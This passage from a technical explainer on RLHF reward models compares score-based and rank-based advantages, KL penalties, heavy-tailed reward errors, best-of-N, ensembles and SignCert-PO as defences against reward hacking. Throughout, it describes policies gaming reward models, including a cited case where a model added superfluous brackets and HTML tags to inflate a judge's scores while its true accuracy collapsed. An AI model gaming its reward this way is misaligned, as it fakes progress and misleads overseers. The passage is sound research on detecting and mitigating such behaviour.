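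In the running example, requiring two of the three signals to agree on each pair gives the full order B, C, A, D. Requiring all three to agree leaves only two pairs, B above D and C above D. A stricter threshold gives more reliable pairs but fewer of them, and it cannot remove an error that all the judges share. Two people checked each consensus ranking in the benchmark and agreed 89% of the time. Yu and colleagues kept the 1,002 rankings that both people considered valid. Their check supports these rankings, but it does not show whether averaging the judges' scores would have worked as well.

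Yu and colleagues restored some cardinal information when they trained their own reward model on similar consensus data. If three responses have consensus scores of 5, 2 and 1, the model is penalized more for reversing the first two than for reversing the last two. The training reward also gave partial credit for scores close to the consensus. Replacing these graded signals with a reward for exact matches only lowered accuracy on the benchmark from 81.9% to 78.2%. The change removed several signals at once, so the drop does not measure the value of weighting reversals by the size of the gap.

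## Which survives distribution shift and reward hacking better, strength or order?

Some errors in scores do not affect the ranks derived from them, but an error that places a worse response above a better one does. Training makes such errors more common. As the policy changes, it produces responses unlike those the reward model learned from, which is a form of distribution shift. Training also favours responses that the reward model overrates, which leads to reward hacking, where the measured reward rises without the improvement developers wanted.

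### Three kinds of reward error

Suppose responses W, X, Y and Z have true values of 4, 3, 2 and 1. The table shows the advantages that GRPO and the rank-based method GOPO compute from correct scores and from three faulty sets of scores.

| Error | Scores for W, X, Y, Z | GRPO | GOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | 2, 0.67, −0.67, −2 |
| Stretched scale | 20, 3, 2, 1 | 1.72, −0.45, −0.57, −0.70 | 2, 0.67, −0.67, −2 |
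| Extreme overestimate | 4, 3, 2, 100 | −0.55, −0.58, −0.60, 1.73 | 0.67, −0.67, −2, 2 |
| Narrow reversal | 4, 4.1, 2, 1 | 0.93, 1.00, −0.59, −1.34 | 0.67, 2, −0.67, −2 |

Stretching the scale does not change the ranks, but under GRPO it makes X less likely, even though X is the second-best response. Balashankar and colleagues looked for such distortions by scoring 100 responses to each of ten prompts with a helpfulness reward model and plotting the scores against the ranks. On most prompts the points deviated from a straight line, by an amount that varied between prompts. This does not prove that the scores were wrong, because the true values may be unevenly spaced too.

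The extreme overestimate puts Z first, although it is the worst response. Without division by the standard deviation, Z's advantage would be 72.75. GRPO reduces it to 1.73, the maximum for a group of four, and GOPO, which uses ranks, reduces it to 2. GOPO also keeps W's advantage positive, while GRPO makes all three better responses less likely. Both methods still reinforce Z the most.

In the narrow reversal, X scores 0.1 points above W. GRPO gives the two almost the same advantage, while GOPO gives X three times as much as W. Ranks therefore don't protect against reversals, and they can enlarge the effect of a narrow one.

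### Reversals among the best responses

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, calculated which errors do the most harm. They assume that the true and measured rewards are both spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the starting policy's responses, as percentiles are. This rules out errors of scale, so the analysis covers only errors of order. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy for the measured reward has a true win rate against the starting policy of

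$$\frac{\int_0^1 t(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du},$$

where $t(u)$ is the true percentile of the responses with measured percentile $u$. The exponential factor gives the highest measured percentiles most of the weight. The KL divergence depends only on $\beta$, whatever the errors.

The next table shows the formula's results for two faulty reward models. One reverses the order within the worse half of the responses, and the other within the better half.

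| $\beta$ | KL divergence | No errors | Worse half reversed | Better half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 58% | 57% | 56% |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 81% | 79% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| 0.02 | 2.91 | 98% | 98% | 52% |

Both faulty models order 75% of random pairs correctly, so overall accuracy cannot distinguish them. Yet reversing the order within the worse half of responses barely lowers the win rate, while reversing it within the better half produces the typical pattern of reward hacking, in which the win rate rises and then falls back toward 50%. In the paper's calculations, ranking only the top 10% of responses correctly brought the win rate close to the best possible at moderate KL divergence.

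Such excellent responses are rare in the starting policy's output, so Zhang and colleagues took responses from stronger models and had GPT-4.1 refine a rubric until it separated the best of them. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the rubric scores. On medical prompts, its win rate against a stronger version of the same model was 21.7% with the initial rubrics. Refining the rubrics on one pair of good responses raised this to 22.4%, on one pair of great responses to 26.5%, and on four diverse pairs of great responses to 34.4%. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged the winners, which favours the method, but the model's score on the separate HealthBench test also rose, from 0.30 to 0.35.

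### Accuracy and calibration as responses change

Reward models make many mistakes even without distribution shift. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) reports 72.3% accuracy on unseen pairs that resembled the training data. The model's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 14.5 percentage points, so its preference strengths were also unreliable.

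The reward model's ordering of responses then becomes less accurate as the policy changes. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) trained models to summarize Reddit posts, with a large "gold" reward model standing in for human judgment. A smaller reward model, trained on the gold model's choices, supplied the rewards. As the KL divergence grew, the smaller model's accuracy on the policy's own responses fell toward 50%, the accuracy of random guessing.

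*Helping or Herding?* found a similar decline by comparing reward models with each other. Every 2,000 steps of policy training, the researchers sampled five summaries of each post and measured how closely pairs of reward models agreed on the ranking. Agreement fell during training, especially with a weak KL penalty. It was also lower between reward models built on separately pretrained language models. Even before policy training began, two such reward models disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time.

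More data of the same kind would not solve the problem. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a reward model of limited capacity cannot match human preferences everywhere, so training fits it best to the responses in its data. Even with unlimited comparisons of the starting policy's responses, it may fit the current policy's responses poorly. They correct for this by refitting the reward model several times during training and giving each old comparison the weight

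$$w = \frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)\,\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_1(y^+\mid x)\,\pi_1(y^-\mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy and $\pi_1$ the starting one. If both responses have become three times as likely, the comparison counts nine times as much. The method needs no new labels, and it improved the final policy on summarization and chat tasks. But a few comparisons can end up with most of the weight, which makes the fit noisier.

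Accuracy can also recover during training. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, periodically reset the KL penalty so that it measured distance from the current policy instead of the original one. They tracked the reward model's Bradley–Terry loss on the policy's latest responses. This loss reflects errors in both the order of the responses and the gaps between their scores. After each reset, the reward rose quickly, and the loss fell once the reward levelled off.

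Process reward models provide evidence about strength alone. After each step of a solution, they estimate how likely it is to end in a correct answer. According to *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), these estimates were consistently too high, and more so for weaker models' solutions and for harder problems. Recalibrating the reward models removed most of the average error. If every solution to a problem were overestimated by the same amount, their ranking would not change.

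These studies show that both order and strength become less reliable, but not which degrades faster. None of them trained otherwise identical policies on a reward model's scores and on its ranks, then compared them as the responses shifted.

### Shrinking gaps and drifting normalizers

Part of the decline in accuracy may come from the responses growing more alike. For the best policy under a KL penalty, with $\eta = 1/\beta$, the average reward rises at a rate equal to its variance:

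$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] = \operatorname{Var}_{\pi}(r).$$

A reward with a maximum cannot keep rising, so its variance must eventually approach zero. In the error-free column of the win-rate table, the standard deviation of the rewards falls from 0.29 for the starting policy to 0.10 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.02 at $\beta = 0.02$.

The reward model's random errors need not shrink at the same time. Suppose the true values and the errors are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations $s$ and $e$. The share of pairs that the reward model orders correctly is then

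$$\frac12 + \frac1\pi \arctan\frac{s}{e}.$$

This is 92% when $s$ is four times $e$, 75% when they are equal, and 58% when $s$ is a quarter of $e$. Accuracy can therefore fall toward 50% even if the error on individual responses stays the same size.

Here the size of the gaps between rewards is useful. If training subtracts only the group's mean, the advantages shrink as the gaps do, though errors in the rewards keep them from vanishing. GRPO and GOPO restore the advantages to full size, so they amplify noise more late in training.

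Some pipelines also divide rewards by a standard deviation that they update during training. If it falls from 2 to 0.5, the same gap in score produces four times the gap in reward, which weakens the KL penalty as much as dividing $\beta$ by four. The running mean also lags behind rising scores. If each step keeps 99% of the old mean and scores rise by 0.02 points per step, it ends up about 2 points too low. Standardizing in this way did not prevent collapse in the tests of Preference as Reward (PAR).

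### Heavy-tailed errors under a KL penalty

A KL penalty limits hacking only if hacked responses require enough divergence from the original model. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that the penalty can fail when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of an error above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

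The construction is simple. Choose a high threshold $t$, and let $q(t)$ be the chance that the starting policy produces a response whose measured reward exceeds it. Raise that chance to $1/t$ and leave the policy otherwise unchanged. Because these responses score at least $t$, the average reward rises by about 1 point or more. When $t$ is large, the cost is approximately

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \frac1t \log\frac{1/t}{q(t)}.$$

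The following table gives the exact cost for a heavy tail, $q(t) = t^{-3}$, and a light one, $q(t) = e^{-t}$:

| Threshold | New frequency | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00003 | 1.00 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can gain a point of average measured reward with almost no KL divergence by producing a vastly overrated response one time in a million. Its other responses are no better than before. If the overrated responses become rarer and more extreme, the average measured reward can rise without limit while the KL divergence approaches zero. With a light tail, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain.

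The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues consider it more likely that the reward and the KL divergence would both grow large. They also prove that if the true value and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, the best policy's average true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

Without independence, errors that average zero at every true value are not enough. In the paper's counterexample, true values follow a standard normal distribution. Responses with true values between −1 and 1 have random errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other responses have none. At very high measured rewards, nearly every response is mediocre with a large error, so selecting for ever higher measured rewards brings the average true value back toward zero.

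Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, for heavy tails. The scores of random text and of a Llama chat model's responses were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for text that the larger reward model would score too highly. The best they found scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for the chat model's usual responses, but the chat model was extraordinarily unlikely to produce it. Producing it in 1% of responses would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. They could not search all possible text, and light-tailed scores are only suggestive evidence of light-tailed errors.

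### What bounding the reward changes

A bounded reward removes the cheap gain. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits the increase in average reward to

$$\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}.$$

A KL divergence of 0.013 then allows a gain of at most 0.08. This protection applies to percentiles and PAR. GRPO and GOPO instead bound the advantages, which keeps one very large score from dominating an update. The bound must apply to each response. Kwa and colleagues warn that bounding only the average reward makes the problem worse, because once the average is high enough, the policy gains more by returning to its starting point than by improving.

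Bounding also has a drawback when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. The paper's example is a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to consider huge gains or losses if its reward were clipped.

Bounding rewards does not prevent reversals either. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on school mathematics, with rewards from a small judge that scored correctness from 1 to 5. The judge had the correct answers, but the model learned to raise its scores by adding superfluous brackets and HTML tags. Its true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. With a KL penalty, accuracy instead rose to 55.5%.

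The researchers' proposed method, gradient regularization, reached 67.8%. It penalizes large gradients, which steers training toward policies whose reward barely changes when their parameters change slightly. The reasoning is that a sharp peak in the reward is more likely to be an error than a real improvement. The method could still lead training to a broad region that the judge consistently overrates.

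### How best-of-N goes wrong

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, yet drawing more responses can make its results worse. Suppose 10% of the responses to a prompt are good, 0.1% are bad but overrated, and the rest are ordinary. The reward model scores good responses above ordinary ones and the overrated ones above everything else. Best-of-N returns a good response if the sample contains at least one good response and no overrated ones, which has probability

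$$0.999^N - 0.899^N.$$

| Responses drawn | 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of returning a good one | 10% | 65% | 95% | 90% | 37% | 1% |

The results are the same whether the overrated response scores slightly above the good ones or a million points above them.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse this trade-off in general. Their bound depends on coverage, which measures how readily the starting policy produces the responses of a better policy $\pi^*$:

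$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

If $\pi^*$ produces only the good responses in the example, in their original proportions, $C$ is 10. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the starting policy's responses, and $R_{\max}$ the highest possible reward. Once $N$ is large enough relative to $C$, the shortfall in true reward compared with $\pi^*$ is at most about

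$$\frac{R_{\max}\,C}{N} + \sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon,$$

apart from constants and a logarithmic factor. More samples reduce the first term because they are more likely to include a good response. They increase the second because they also reach more of the rare responses that the reward model overrates. Even with the best choice of $N$, the shortfall can be proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the best possible method achieves $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the powers alone are about 0.046 and 0.01.

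Huang and colleagues reach the better rate with a pessimistic method, which distrusts high scores on rare responses. It returns each response with probability

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\hat r(x,y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\hat r$ is the measured reward and $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A response's probability therefore rises only in proportion to its score above $\lambda$, not exponentially as under a KL penalty. Suppose ordinary, good and overrated responses score 0, 1 and 2. With $\beta = 0.102$, $\lambda$ is 0, and the method returns a good response 98% of the time and an overrated one 2% of the time. Drawing more samples only brings it closer to these figures.

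The method relies on the size of the scores. If the overrated response scored 100, the same $\beta$ would give it a 97% chance, and the reward model's mean squared error would be so large that the guarantee would be of little use. Converting the scores to percentiles first, with a suitable $\beta$, would bring the chance back to about 2%, whatever the raw score. In this example, the best protection comes from using order to limit the scores and then relying cautiously on their limited size.

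In tests on school mathematics, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as the number of samples grew, while the pessimistic method avoided this decline. Developers still have to choose $\beta$, and the best value depends on coverage and the reward model's error, which they may not know.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

Developers can also look for unreliable scores by training several reward models and measuring how much they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining $k$ scores:

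$$\bar r = \frac1k\sum_i r_i, \qquad \min_i r_i, \qquad \bar r - \lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2.$$

The mean can still be high for a response that one model greatly overrates. The minimum avoids this if at least one model does not overrate the response, and the variance penalty lowers the reward when the models disagree.

Their ensembles had five reward models, trained on the same data with different random seeds, and a larger reward model provided the true reward. With best-of-N sampling from up to 12,500 responses, ensembles raised the final true reward by about 30% over single models. When a quarter of the training labels were wrong, the improvement was up to about 75%. With these labels, taking the mean of the five scores still led to reward hacking, but taking the minimum or penalizing variance did not. In reinforcement learning, both of these methods needed a small KL penalty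 of 0.01 to prevent hacking. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

The minimum and the variance penalty need scores on a common scale. Suppose three reward models score responses P and Q to the same prompt, and we then add 10 to both of the third model's scores. The third model still predicts the same preferences.

| Response | Three scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
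|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2, 3, −1 | 1.33 | −1 | −0.11 |
| Q | 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| P, after the shift | 2, 3, 9 | 4.67 | 2 | −0.11 |
| Q, after the shift | 1, 1, 11 | 4.33 | 1 | −6.78 |

The mean favours P both times, but the minimum and the variance penalty switch from Q to P. *Helping or Herding?* notes that the median has the same problem, and adds a small penalty on $(r(x,y^+)+r(x,y^-))^2$ when training each reward model, which pulls the two scores in every pair toward a sum of zero. Units also matter, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance. The developer would then have to halve $\lambda$ to keep the same ranking.

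Later results were less favourable to the cautious rules. In *Helping or Herding?*, the minimum generally did worse than the other rules, and the plain mean was usually at or near the top. Diversity among the reward models mattered more than the choice of rule. With best-of-N on Reddit summaries, outputs chosen by a single reward model had an average win rate of 85.3% against the starting policy. Averaging five models that differed only in fine-tuning raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with separate pretraining runs raised it to 90%.

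The ensembles still failed when all their members made the same mistake, as with correlated judges. About 8% of responses in the helpfulness data were lists, but after training on an ensemble the share was roughly 50%. Summaries doubled in length, while training for factual accuracy produced short summaries with fewer numbers. Every reward model in the ensemble favoured these patterns, so disagreement between the models could not be used to detect them.

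Researchers have also tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) surveys ensembles whose reward models share one network and differ only in their final layer, and others whose models differ in small trainable additions called LoRA adapters. In a direct comparison, the LoRA ensembles were more effective against reward hacking.

Another warning sign of reward hacking needs only one reward model, so unlike ensemble disagreement, it does not depend on several models making different errors. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) train a reward model to keep only the information about a response that helps predict preferences. In tests with four language models and 15 datasets, hacked responses consistently lay far from the starting policy's responses in the reward model's internal representation. They penalize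 that distance during training, but a new and better kind of response could also lie far away and be penalized.

### Would a small change reverse the update?

Ono and colleagues test each response's advantage separately. Their method, SignCert-PO, asks how much the reward model would have to change before training pushed a response's probability in the opposite direction. Most reward models compute a score as $w^\top h + b$, where $h$ is a list of features from the network and $w$ and $b$ belong to its final layer. When training subtracts only the group mean, the advantage is

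$$A_j = w^\top (h_j - \bar h),$$

where $\bar h$ is the group's average feature list. Changing $w$ by a distance $\tau$ can change the advantage by at most $\tau\,\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert$, so the smallest change that can bring it to zero is

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert}.$$

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by $1-\epsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\epsilon$ is the size of the reward-model change to guard against. Developers set $\epsilon$ to a quantile of the $\Delta_j$ values in the batch, so the reward's unit cancels. In the running example, A, B, C and D have helpfulness advantages of 4.5, −0.5, −1.5 and −2.5 before division by the standard deviation. If all four feature lists are 1 away from their average and $\epsilon$ is 1, the advantages become 3.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. B's advantage changes sign because a small change to the reward model could have put B above the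 mean.

The method therefore uses the size of a gap to assess whether its direction is reliable, which is impossible with ranks alone. The table shows win rates against reference responses, judged by a gold reward model or GPT-4.1 Nano. AlpacaFarm is a set of general instructions.

| Task and policy | Starting policy | One reward model | Variance-penalty ensemble | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
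| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

The variance penalty did worse than a single reward model on all four summary tests. It did better on AlpacaFarm, but only by keeping the policy near its starting level. Each ensemble used three smaller reward models to keep the total size comparable, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

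SignCert-PO did best in five of the six settings. In the sixth, a method that discourages responses unlike the reward model's training data did best, reaching 78.3%. The researchers tuned every method using the gold win rate, which developers would not have in practice. With SignCert-PO, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's responses stayed at around 60%, while it fell toward 50% under ordinary training. SignCert-PO still needed a KL penalty, and the true reward collapsed when that penalty was very weak.

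Ono and colleagues acknowledge that a large error on one response can shift the group mean and reverse the signs of other responses' advantages. In the example with scores of 4, 3, 2 and 100, the best response, W, scores 4 and has an advantage of −23.25 before division by the standard deviation. Unless W's features are very unusual, only a large change to the reward model would make that advantage positive, so SignCert-PO would treat the negative sign as reliable.
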